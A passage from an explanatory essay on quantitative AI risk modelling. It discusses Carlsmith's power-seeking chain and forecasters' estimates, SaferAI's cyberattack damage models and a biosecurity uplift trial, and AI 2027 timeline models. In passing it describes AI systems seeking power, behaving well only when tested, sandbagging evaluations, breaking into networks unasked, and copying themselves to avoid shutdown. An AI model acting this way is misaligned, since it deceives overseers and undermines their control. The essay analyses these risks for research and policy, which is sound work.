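The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about each of the first three steps, although the totals alone make them seem to dismiss the whole idea. Multiplying their probabilities for these steps gives a 42% chance of a world in which dangerous systems are much easier to build than safe ones and there is strong demand for them, twice his figure. Combining their first three probabilities with his last three would raise his total to 10%.

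The disagreement is entirely about what happens next. His last three steps multiply to 25% and theirs to 0.5%, a nearly 50-fold difference. The biggest gap is at the fifth step, where experts also differed from other people in Bates's survey. The last step is partly a question of ethics that no observation would settle, since someone can accept that AI systems will rule the world and still think that this might turn out well.

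The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that somebody could build these powerful planning systems by 2070, but only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by the same date. The definitions differ, so the estimates don't contradict each other, but the gap is surprisingly large. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith says that he became somewhat more sceptical of his own view. He didn't change his mind much, because the written arguments had not persuaded him and because superforecasters have less of a track record on questions that take decades to resolve.

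### Eight weeks of argument

If the probabilities are judgements, we can still ask whether the people who make them respond to evidence and whether some have better judgement than others. The Forecasting Research Institute has studied both questions.

Its first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which paid specialists and superforecasters to make accurate forecasts and to argue well. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. They may hardly have tried. A participant who commented on Carlsmith's post about the superforecasters recalled barely any arguing in their own group.

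*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a more thorough follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute. In the spring of 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, mostly superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

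(These figures are not directly comparable with the six-step chain. The institute counted only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, so a large and prosperous humanity that had lost all control to machines would not qualify.)

The participants' main task was to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that models had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves without help and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

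An expected change is always small when people already have an opinion about the answer, so this one is less discouraging than it sounds. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a sceptic who gives the catastrophe a 1% chance and a worrying result a 20% chance. A worrying result would raise the sceptic's estimate of catastrophe to 3.4%, and a reassuring one would lower it to 0.4%. The worrying result therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 to 1 in favour of catastrophe. Moving from 0.12% to 20% requires a ratio of about 200, which would take four or five independent findings as strong as the worrying result, all favouring catastrophe.

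It is less clear that the same findings would change both groups' views. The questions that mattered most to the worried group were about progress in AI safety research. The sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of harmful power-seeking by real systems, and gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds, which may be sensible but would not measure AI directly.

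The sceptics and the worried group agreed on more than the headline suggests. Each group gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause some severe harm, such as extinction or a 50% fall in population, within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. The median member of the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Questions that resolve in 2030 can do little to test forecasts that differ by four centuries.

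The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants and 38 short-term questions that resolved by the middle of 2025. Across all subjects, including climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than specialists. Language models scored much higher than participants expected on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

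This counts slightly against the superforecasters. It concerns how quickly AI becomes capable, the first step of the chain, and by May 2023 the superforecasters reviewing that step already gave it a higher probability than Carlsmith had in 2021. The two sides differ most on whether people could regain control of a system that had started to seek power, and scores on a mathematics test are very weak evidence about that.

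### Failures that people contain

Real failures should be more informative than test scores. Carlsmith thought it plausible that there would be a series of increasingly severe failures, in which AI systems steal money, seize control of infrastructure or manipulate large numbers of people, and humans stop them each time. These failures would be precursors, like the stuck valve at Davis-Besse.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into another company's computers without being instructed to, and people then shut it down. This would be evidence for the first step, because it shows planning and a dangerous skill, and for the third, because the developers evidently found the system attractive enough to run and had failed to remove the behaviour. It would also be a small version of the fourth step, though damage of $10 million would be only one hundred-thousandth of what that step requires. It would provide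 no evidence about the fifth and sixth steps.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an incident is twice as likely if safe systems are much harder to build as if they are not. The probability of the third step in Carlsmith's chain then rises from 40% to 57%, and his total from 5.1% to 7.3%. The same evidence raises the superforecasters' product from 0.21% to 0.26%. Both estimates rise, but they remain about as far apart as before.

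The incident may also make later steps less likely. Carlsmith expected failures to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, just as reactor accidents turned some countries against nuclear power. If the reaction lowered his fourth step from 65% to 50%, his total would fall back to 5.6%. Something similar seems to have happened in the institute's project. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said one reason was that politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

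So people can reasonably cite the break-in as a cause for worry or the shutdown as a reassurance. The details should help more than the event itself in judging between these views. It matters whether safeguards stopped the agent or somebody happened to notice it, whether it resisted, and what it was trying to achieve. An agent that broke in only to finish an assigned task might have had no use for power afterwards, and such short-lived aims are among Carlsmith's reasons for thinking that the fourth step could fail.

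A record with no incidents is harder to interpret. A system with long-term goals might behave well for years because seeking power openly would risk discovery. By that argument, good behaviour is only weak evidence of safety. But the worried participants in the institute's project said they would be less worried if testers had found no dangerous abilities by 2030.

Testers can also look for the abilities that this kind of deception would need. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches the six steps with narrower claims, including that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. A model that can't tell the difference will have trouble limiting its good behavior to tests. Researchers can test each new model for this ability repeatedly in a laboratory.

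## AI-assisted attacks: measuring single steps of a scenario

Criminals attack computer networks every day, and police forces, government agencies and security firms publish figures on how often they succeed and what it costs. Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks can therefore start from data that Carlsmith didn't have for his chain. The most developed attempt to build such models comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack.

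SaferAI's researchers criticize AI companies' safety rules, most of which say that if a model passes a certain test of dangerous ability, the company will add certain safeguards. Such rules include no estimate of how much damage the model would do, or how much of it the safeguards would prevent. American aviation rules are more specific. They require that failures which would stop a plane from flying and landing safely happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The researchers want to be able to say with 90% confidence, for example, that a model with a given test score will cause more than $1 billion of expected damage a year.

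### From a test score to an amount of damage

The first step is to choose a scenario by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. SaferAI's categories allow 560 combinations. The researchers chose nine, ranging from amateurs' email scams to espionage by governments, and favoured attacks that had been common in the past.

They then estimate four quantities for each scenario and multiply them:

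expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself a chain of probabilities, one for each stage, because the attack fails if any stage fails. The researchers first estimate every number for a world where AI gives attackers no real help, using crime statistics and past cases. To check whether their outside reviewers were paying attention, they gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. This suggests that specialists can spot a badly wrong baseline, but the test covered only one reviewer and doesn't show that the other nine numbers were right.

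SaferAI links the scenario to AI through two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The researchers rank the problems by difficulty and pick about five from each benchmark. For every number in the scenario, they ask specialists what it would be if attackers had an AI model that could solve problems up to a certain difficulty and no harder. The specialists answer separately, discuss their reasons and then answer again. Each time, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between them.

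Here is a simplified version with invented numbers, for gangs that lock a company's files and demand payment.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of then reaching important files | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then locking them | 50% | 50% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 |
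| **Expected damage per year** | **$10 million** | **$40.5 million** |

None of the individual numbers doubles, but the expected damage quadruples. A safety rule based on one ability at a time could easily miss this.

The last step replaces the best guesses with ranges. For a quantity such as the number of attempts, the researchers fit a curve whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

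If a specialist thinks 15 attempts are most likely but the number could be anywhere from 10 to 80, the mean is 25. Using 25 in the table instead of 15 raises the expected damage to $67.5 million. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for each number from its curve, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of total damage. Each run takes all its values from the same specialist, so that one person's pessimistic estimates stay together.

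This way of combining specialists' estimates gives outliers a lot of influence over the average. Suppose eight of nine specialists agree with the table and the ninth expects 150 attempts per gang. The ninth specialist's runs give $405 million, and the average over all nine is $81 million, twice the result for the other eight. The median is still $40.5 million.

### Nine specialists and five imaginary ones

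The SaferAI researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked on a single scenario, in which criminals attack small companies and demand a ransom. For a full set of answers, each person had to estimate ten numbers at each of five levels of AI ability, which makes 50 estimates, and everyone had to do this twice.

The specialists disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about the chance of success at each stage, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Part of the reason is arithmetic, since a stage that succeeds 60% of the time can improve by at most two-thirds, whereas the number of attempts has no ceiling. But some answers were odd. One specialist's figure for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the baseline without AI, and another specialist gave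 the same answer for every level of AI ability. Outliers skewed the averages, as they did in the invented example, and the mean estimate of total risk was above the range that contained the middle half of the results.

Nine scenarios would have required thousands of estimates, so the researchers also had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary security specialists. On the ransom scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and its estimates of the increase in total risk could be less than a tenth of the human specialists'. The language model sometimes estimated a smaller effect for a more capable AI than for a weaker one, which makes no sense because the stronger AI could by definition do everything the weaker one could.

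It's hard to say which set of estimates is better, because nobody knows the true values. Even a close match wouldn't show that the estimates are accurate, because the language model learned from text written by people like these specialists. Jackson and colleagues also point out in their workshop paper *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that using AI to estimate the danger of AI is circular, which could become a serious problem if future systems have reasons to distort their answers.

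Subject to those reservations, the expected damage in the models was higher with the best AI systems of 2025 in seven of the nine scenarios, and would be much higher still with systems able to solve every benchmark problem. In the models, AI did not consistently help amateurs more than professionals, or the reverse. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and say they published them so that critics could identify which numbers they disagree with. That seems a fair reason, and an advantage over arguing that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime, which hardly any data could contradict.

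The method probably understates the harm from the rarest and worst attacks. The specialists' ranges cover uncertainty about the average damage, but not how much damage varies from one attack to another. If a few enormous events cause most of the harm, as with the cost of nuclear accidents, an average based on ordinary cases will be too low.

### Networks and missing scenarios

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) model deceptive emails as a case study, using a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of causes and effects in which each item has a table of probabilities that depend on the items with arrows leading to it. SaferAI also draws its scenarios as Bayesian networks, but mostly to multiply together the estimates for the stages of one attack. Jackson and her co-authors want a network that covers the whole situation, including defences,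 so that a government or company could judge whether the risk had passed the threshold for an audit or a pause.

A Bayesian network makes it easier to represent causes that affect several stages at once, and to update the estimate when new evidence arrives. But somebody has to supply many more probabilities. An item with five yes-or-no causes needs a table of 32, and one with ten needs 1,024. Given how much nine specialists disagreed about ten numbers, it is doubtful that anybody could fill in a thousand well. An ordinary Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so it is poorly suited to a contest in which attackers and defenders adapt to each other.

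Neither approach does much about missing scenarios. SaferAI's networks leave out the term that modellers normally add for unlisted ways of succeeding. Workshop participants thought that such models may in effect give only a lower bound on the total risk. The models don't guarantee even a lower bound, though, because the estimates for the listed scenarios could be too high. The same difficulty arose with reactions that Castle Bravo's designers hadn't considered and with accidents not considered in the reactor study.

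In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) try to model the missing scenarios mathematically. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has. They propose moving events steadily from the third group to the second. One team writes a detailed story of a disaster, a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how often such a disaster would happen and what it would cost, and the first team then writes another story. The proposal has a precedent in American terrorism insurance, where the government sends insurers a precise description of an invented attack and asks what they would have to pay.

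Suppose an imagined catastrophe would happen λ times a year and cost ξ on average, so the expected loss is λ × ξ a year. An analyst who doesn't go in for speculation will still take some of these events into account, say a share π of them. That analyst's error is

(π − 1) × λ × ξ

which is negative whenever π is below 1. With invented figures of one event in 200 years, a cost of $100 billion and π at 20%, the speculators count $500 million a year and the unspeculative analyst counts $100 million, an error of −$400 million.

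This formula measures the analyst's error against the speculators' own estimate, which may be wrong. If the event would really happen only once in 2,000 years, the true expected loss is $50 million a year, and the analyst who ignored most of the story is much closer to it. Carpenter and his co-authors acknowledge that for an imagined disaster "there is no reality check", but their main treatment of this problem assumes that the underwriters' errors cancel out on average. They also consider what happens if people panic, and argue that keeping the storytellers apart from the underwriters lets the underwriters be sceptical. This separation should help, but underwriters who have never seen a similar event have little evidence to test the story against. A vivid story can also seem more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely.

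The chance of a particular attack at a particular place and time is practically zero, so for the underwriters' estimate to be useful, it has to cover a range of similar events, and someone must decide which events to include. If two scenarios overlap and the analyst adds their losses, the total counts some of the risk twice. Speculation seems more useful for finding which steps to measure or which defences to build than for producing a total.

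### A trial with 153 novices

One fear is that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers have directly measured one step of this scenario, whether AI helps untrained people do difficult laboratory work. In a randomised trial with 153 participants, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared novices who could use AI with others who had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people and five people respectively.

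This is a proper link test, but only nine people finished. If AI made no difference, each finisher was about equally likely to come from either group, and the chance of exactly four coming from the AI group was about 25%. If AI doubled a novice's chance of finishing, about two-thirds of the finishers should have come from the AI group, and the chance of exactly four was about 10%. The result favours no effect over a doubling by a likelihood ratio of only about 2.4, but it favours no effect over a fivefold gain by at least 30 to 1.

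A later analysis estimated that AI multiplied success on a single task by about 1.4, with a range that includes no effect. Gains of that size compound. If a scenario had four such steps and AI made each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing all four would be almost four times as high, as long as no step was already close to certain. A model that applies the trial's result to several steps should therefore use the whole range, including the possibility of no gain.

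The trial used models from mid-2025, so its results don't show how much the models of late 2026 would help. Murray and colleagues give this as a reason to rely on benchmarks instead, since trials are expensive and their evidence goes out of date with the models tested. The trial also provides little evidence about people trained in biology, who might gain more from AI because they can tell good advice from bad, or less because they need it less.

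But an outdated trial can still test forecasters. Researchers could give specialists the benchmark scores of the mid-2025 models and ask them, without showing them the trial's results, how many novices would finish. Specialists who expected most of the AI group to succeed would deserve less trust in their forecasts about the next generation of models. SaferAI's researchers want to do something similar in cybersecurity by registering their predictions before a trial starts.

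In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute collected expert forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk. These forecasts are about death tolls, so they depend not only on laboratory success but also on how many people would attempt an attack, whether they could carry out the remaining steps and how well governments would respond. Given the laboratory result, a forecaster who thought that the models of 2025 would make novices five times as successful should lower the forecast, but one who was worried about trained biologists or later models has much less reason to change it.

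Luca Righetti has tried to connect the two. According to Murray and colleagues, he supposed that AI raised the share of science undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and estimated how much more likely this would make an epidemic started by a lone attacker. Judging by the numbers who finished in the trial, the difference between the groups could plausibly be anywhere from about ten points in favour of the internet to about seven in favour of AI. A ten-point gain therefore looks too high for those novices with those models, but a gain of five points is quite possible and would still be a large increase on 6.6%.

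### Testing a model before the disaster

In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues published the conclusions of a workshop where 22 specialists discussed topics including how to test a model of an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened. Researchers have poor records even of near misses. In cybersecurity, databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI helped find or exploit them, and estimates of the damage from attacks vary widely between sources.

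The baseline of crime without AI is also disappearing. Once most criminals use AI for some of their work, nobody will be able to observe what they would have achieved without it. Estimating the difference AI makes would then require trials with recruited volunteers, who may not behave much like criminals.

Outsiders could check some of the predictions made by SaferAI's models. One model implies that when AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, each gang will carry out many more attacks in which it both locks and steals a company's data, enough for security firms to notice. If the number of such attacks stayed flat, that would be evidence against the model, though perhaps weak evidence, because defences improve and criminals change their habits over the same period. An increase would be just as hard to interpret, since AI would be only one of several possible causes.

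The workshop paper recommends partial validation, which amounts to using link tests. A trial like the one with novices can replace a guess with a measurement, or show that the guess was bad. But the chance that an AI-assisted attacker gets into a network, unlike the cross-section of uranium, changes with every new model and every improvement in security. The paper therefore also recommends that modellers keep a list of their assumptions and the evidence for each, and revise their estimates after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI.

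Sensitivity analysis can show which pieces are most worth testing. In the ransom example, doubling any of the numbers doubles the damage, so the priority for testing depends on how wrong each number could be. The chance of reaching important files can't rise above 100%, which would take the total from $40.5 million to $67.5 million. The number of attempts could be wrong by a factor of ten. A researcher with money for one study should probably spend it on counting attempts, even though the stages of an attack are easier to test in a laboratory.

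A related check uses Shapley values, which divide a model's result among its inputs by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. If the same inputs matter most whichever specialists supply the numbers, the model is at least consistent. Two models that disagree about the amount of damage may also agree about which defence would prevent the most, which may be all that someone choosing between defences needs to know. But agreement is weaker evidence if both models use the same specialists or the same benchmarks. None of these checks can show that a consistent model is correct.

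Dependence between the steps is harder to deal with. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. Most current models assume that their inputs are independent, although an AI system that is good at one stage of an attack is likely to be good at others. SaferAI's method removes part of this problem because each estimate is made for a stated level of AI ability. The stated level could still be wrong, because testers may fail to bring out everything an AI system can do, or the system may deliberately underperform, known as sandbagging.

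Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model does poorly on the benchmarks, and specialists conclude that an attacker using it has a 20% chance of success at each of three stages. The chance of completing all three is 0.8%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests missed the model's real ability, in which case each stage would succeed 80% of the time. If the modeller adjusts each stage separately, its chance rises to 26% and the total to 1.8%. But the tests are either right about all three stages or wrong about all three, so the correct total is

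0.9 × 0.2³ + 0.1 × 0.8³ = 5.8%

This is more than three times the total from adjusting the stages separately, and seven times the original estimate. Nearly all of the estimated risk now comes from the possibility that the tests were wrong. Murray and colleagues expect the same in full-sized models, where the chance of having underestimated the AI would matter more than any other input.

Testers could measure some of this dependence by letting an AI system attempt a whole attack in a simulated network. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs such simulations, called cyber ranges, and the workshop paper welcomes them as closer to real conditions than a list of separate problems. If a system completes whole attacks more often than its results on the separate stages imply, multiplying those results underestimates the chance that an attack succeeds. Simulations can't measure how many criminals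 would use the system or how often they would try, and SaferAI's specialists disagreed most about numbers of this kind.

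## AI that speeds up AI research: curves, dates and graded forecasts

SaferAI asked specialists what attackers could do with an AI of a given ability, but not when such an AI would arrive. Other modellers have tried to calculate the date with equations that describe AI research itself. AI companies increasingly use AI in this research, so each improvement could speed up the next, a process called recursive self-improvement (RSI). *RSI Is the New AGI* traces it to early ideas about an "intelligence explosion", which I. J. Good set out in 1965. Unlike Carlsmith's chain, these equations are mechanism models, so people can compare them with new data.

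### The return on research

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies a standard equation for the growth of ideas to AI:

dA/dt = k × A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the AI software, E is research effort, and k is a constant. The parameter λ measures how strongly extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the speed of progress. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

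Now suppose that AI does the research, so effort grows in proportion to A. Replacing E with A gives

dA/dt = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

The growth rate of A is then k × A^(λ − β), and how it changes depends on the ratio λ/β, the return on research. If the ratio is below 1, the growth rate falls as the software improves. If it is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially. If it is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising and A becomes infinite on a specific date, as the population does in von Foerster's model.

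Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows how long ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took a year.

| Length of each doubling | Return on research | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times the one before | above 1 | 3.2 years |
| the same | 1 | 10 years |
| 1.2 times the one before | below 1 | 26 years |

The values 0.7 and 1.2 are close to the central estimates in two models that the same group published eight months apart.

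In this scheme, the self-expanding factory has a return of 1 until its ore runs out. The self-compiling compiler's return is far below 1, because it finds fewer improvements on each pass. The LessWrong commenter who compared them also asked modellers to check that their equations did not predict a self-improving AI wiping out humanity in 1982. Programmers were already using software to write software by then, so a carelessly built model could put the start of the explosion decades too early.

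To pass that test, a model has to include the share of research tasks, f, that AI can do at a given time. If AI does those tasks almost instantly and people still have to do the rest, research goes 1 / (1 − f) times as fast. Automating 5% of the work raises the speed by about 5%, automating half doubles it, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100.

The return on research is much harder to measure. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed estimating such returns from history, including the evolution of the human brain, and argued that an intelligence explosion would be fast. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists his paper among qualitative arguments and oversimplified calculations. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden later used a narrower record, the trend in how efficiently AI systems reach a given level of performance. This trend is closer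 to the quantity in the equation, but people did most of the research behind it, with more computing power every year.

The researchers also have to decide what counts as effort. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* counts only the computing power used for experiments. Under that assumption, a million AI researchers would achieve nothing without more chips, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that the loop will weaken because more work gets lost or repeated as companies put more AI agents on a problem, so progress will look closer to a straight line.

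### A curve with a date built in

The best-known attempt to predict when this will happen is AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence in 2027. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025, along with a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of an AI company's programmers much faster and more cheaply than people.

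The simpler of the AI 2027 model's two versions extrapolates METR's time horizons. An AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. The model starts in 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a constant doubling time, and another 40% to a "superexponential" curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

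They published no equation for this curve, so a computational physicist who writes as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked it out:

H = H₀ × (1 − α × t / T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

H₀ is the initial horizon, T₀ the initial doubling time and α the 10% reduction. Because the exponent is negative (about −6.6), H becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero. This happens after T₀ / α, or 45 months, for any H₀.

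The date therefore depends surprisingly little on how good AI is now or how good it needs to be. One of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while a colleague thought six weeks would be enough. With working years of 2,000 hours, the accelerating curve reaches six weeks after about 29 months and ten years after about 37. With a constant doubling time, the two thresholds would be 28 months apart instead of 8. Starting the accelerating curve at 15 billionths of a second instead of 15 minutes delays reaching ten years by only 8 months. A Reddit user who made the same change in the full simulation found that the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

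The accelerating curve is also hard to tell from the ordinary one until late on.

| Months after the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 hour | 1.1 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

Nine months of data could hardly separate them, since METR's measurements have wide error bars.

These figures leave out a second source of acceleration. In every run of the simulation, including the "exponential" ones, AI also speeds up research as it improves. Titotal ran that part of the model backwards, as in the 1982 test but on a smaller scale. It implied that AI research in 2025 was going about 66% faster than in 2022, but one of the forecasters who built the model had estimated that AI tools had made it only 3 to 30% faster. This mismatch with the recent past makes the model a poor guide to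 the next few years.

The forecasters preferred a second version, which adds several more steps between good test scores and a superhuman coder. Its write-up described fitting an S-curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skill. Titotal found that the code used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves instead of the fitted curve. Lifland replied that the curve had influenced those choices, and agreed to make this clearer.

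Lifland checked the critique for errors before it came out. He disagreed with titotal about method but conceded several points. He dropped an argument for acceleration that, if valid, would have implied slower growth, and he accepted that a widely shared graph did not represent the model's runs. He then updated the model, treating α as uncertain, and the update pushed his estimates back by about two years.

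The two sides still disagree about whether the horizon should ever become infinite. The AI Futures Project reasons that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, and that only an infinite horizon can represent this. The write-up of the original model treated this as less certain, because METR measures whether an AI succeeds at a task, not whether it beats a person, and both AIs and people succeed less often as tasks get longer. Titotal objects that an infinite horizon, taken literally, means a task that would take a person infinite time, and thinks people could accomplish a great deal in a very large but finite number of years. Even if the AI Futures Project is right about the distant future, that doesn't show that the curve is already bending upwards, or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the one before rather than 2%.

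### Correcting the model moved the date by five years

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this with the AI Futures Model, which has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding. In the second, AI improves its "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI does all the research and improves itself. The inputs include forecasts of a company's computing power and staff, how much experiments limit progress, and how fast research taste improves. The project says that only some of the values are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

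With median values and an accelerating curve, the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one puts it in December 2031. About two of the five extra years arise because AI speeds up research less before that point in the new model. The old model left out the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, the β in the equation above, so an AI that doubled the speed of research would double the rate of progress forever. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before the superhuman coder arrived. Slower growth in computing power and staff adds about a year, treating experiments as a bottleneck adds about another, and updated estimates of other parameters account for the remaining year.

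So corrections to the equations changed the forecast more than new evidence about AI did. The modellers acknowledge this, which is reassuring about their honesty, but nobody knows how many such errors remain in the model. Lifland's own parameters gave late 2030 for the full automation of coding, but he moved his personal median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes. He gave a 10% chance that it would happen by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2085.

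The project also changed its view of what would happen after AI automated research. In the old model, each doubling of research speed then took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long if better research taste were the only thing driving it, though the doublings still get faster in 38% of the simulations. Growing computing power also helps in the new model, so the 1.2 figure does not mean that progress would stall. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, expected little new evidence on this within a year and thought that arguments over how to model it mattered more for now.

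The assumption that titotal attacked is still there as an adjustable parameter, which sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon becomes. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa, points out that this one parameter can move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to pin it down, so he built a model without them, using 8 parameters instead of 33. In the notation used above, it is

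dA/dt = (L / (1 − f))^a × C^c × A^(1 − β)

*L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is computing power, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, which rises along an S-curve towards 100%. The exponents *a* and *c* set how much labour and computing power contribute, respectively. In Kwa's ranges, *a* is fairly small. If *a* is 0.2, automating 99% of the work multiplies effective labour by 100 but the speed of research by only 2.5.

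Even so, the median run passes 99% automation in 2032, largely because computing power keeps growing. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will have AI surpassing human researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down. He based his model on the larger one and took his parameter values from other forecasting models and from asking around, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be. He also wrote that testing the model on data from before 2026 is probably impossible, since AI automated very little research before 2025. A commenter suggested using the change during 2025. If AI did at most 20% of the work at the start of that year and 37.5% at the end, automation is rising steeply. That would be a good test, but nobody has measured either percentage.

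### An S-curve through the same points

METR's data also fit a forecast of slowing progress. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of the 15 leading models in METR's data. The best fit was steepest on 6 June 2025, so on this curve progress was already slowing when the paper appeared in February 2026.

The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison is unfair, as Ge and his co-authors admit. They fitted the S-curve to minimise errors in the horizon itself, so missing by half an hour counts the same for a model with a four-hour horizon as for one with a one-minute horizon, and the newest few models largely decide the fit. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, where being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for every model, so its curve was bound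 to score badly when judged on errors in the horizon itself.

They also propose that a model's horizon is the product of its basic ability and its ability to reason step by step, each following its own S-curve. By their estimate, basic ability passed its steepest point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. They prove that a series of S-curves multiplied together can look like continuous exponential growth, which ends when new breakthroughs stop coming. But their forecast was nearly the same as METR's until July 2026, so most of the disagreement was about the future.

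Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reports that the next model released went against their forecast. Its author also wrote the AI 2027 story, so he is not a neutral judge. He agrees that every exponential eventually levels off, but says this is no reason to expect it to do so just when somebody analyses the data. He suggests that if we knew nothing else about AI, we could assume that a trend that has lasted seven years will last about seven more, with a 22% chance of ending within two. That is a sensible default for someone with no model, but it doesn't help determine whether the trend is exponential or faster.

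A few high measurements are strong evidence against a plateau in 2025, but much weaker evidence for AI 2027's accelerating curve over METR's straight exponential. Comparing those two will also get harder, because METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). Most of the difference in the table of the two AI 2027 curves comes after that point. Kokotajlo had worried in December that METR would stop being able to measure horizons, and that people might then not notice if horizons were rising very fast.

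### The forecasters mark their own work

The AI 2027 story makes many dated predictions besides its curve. The forecasters' own review, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the forecast pace.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
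| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, against a central run of the model | pace of 1 | 1.04 |
| 80% time horizon, against the published graph | pace of 1 | 0.66 |

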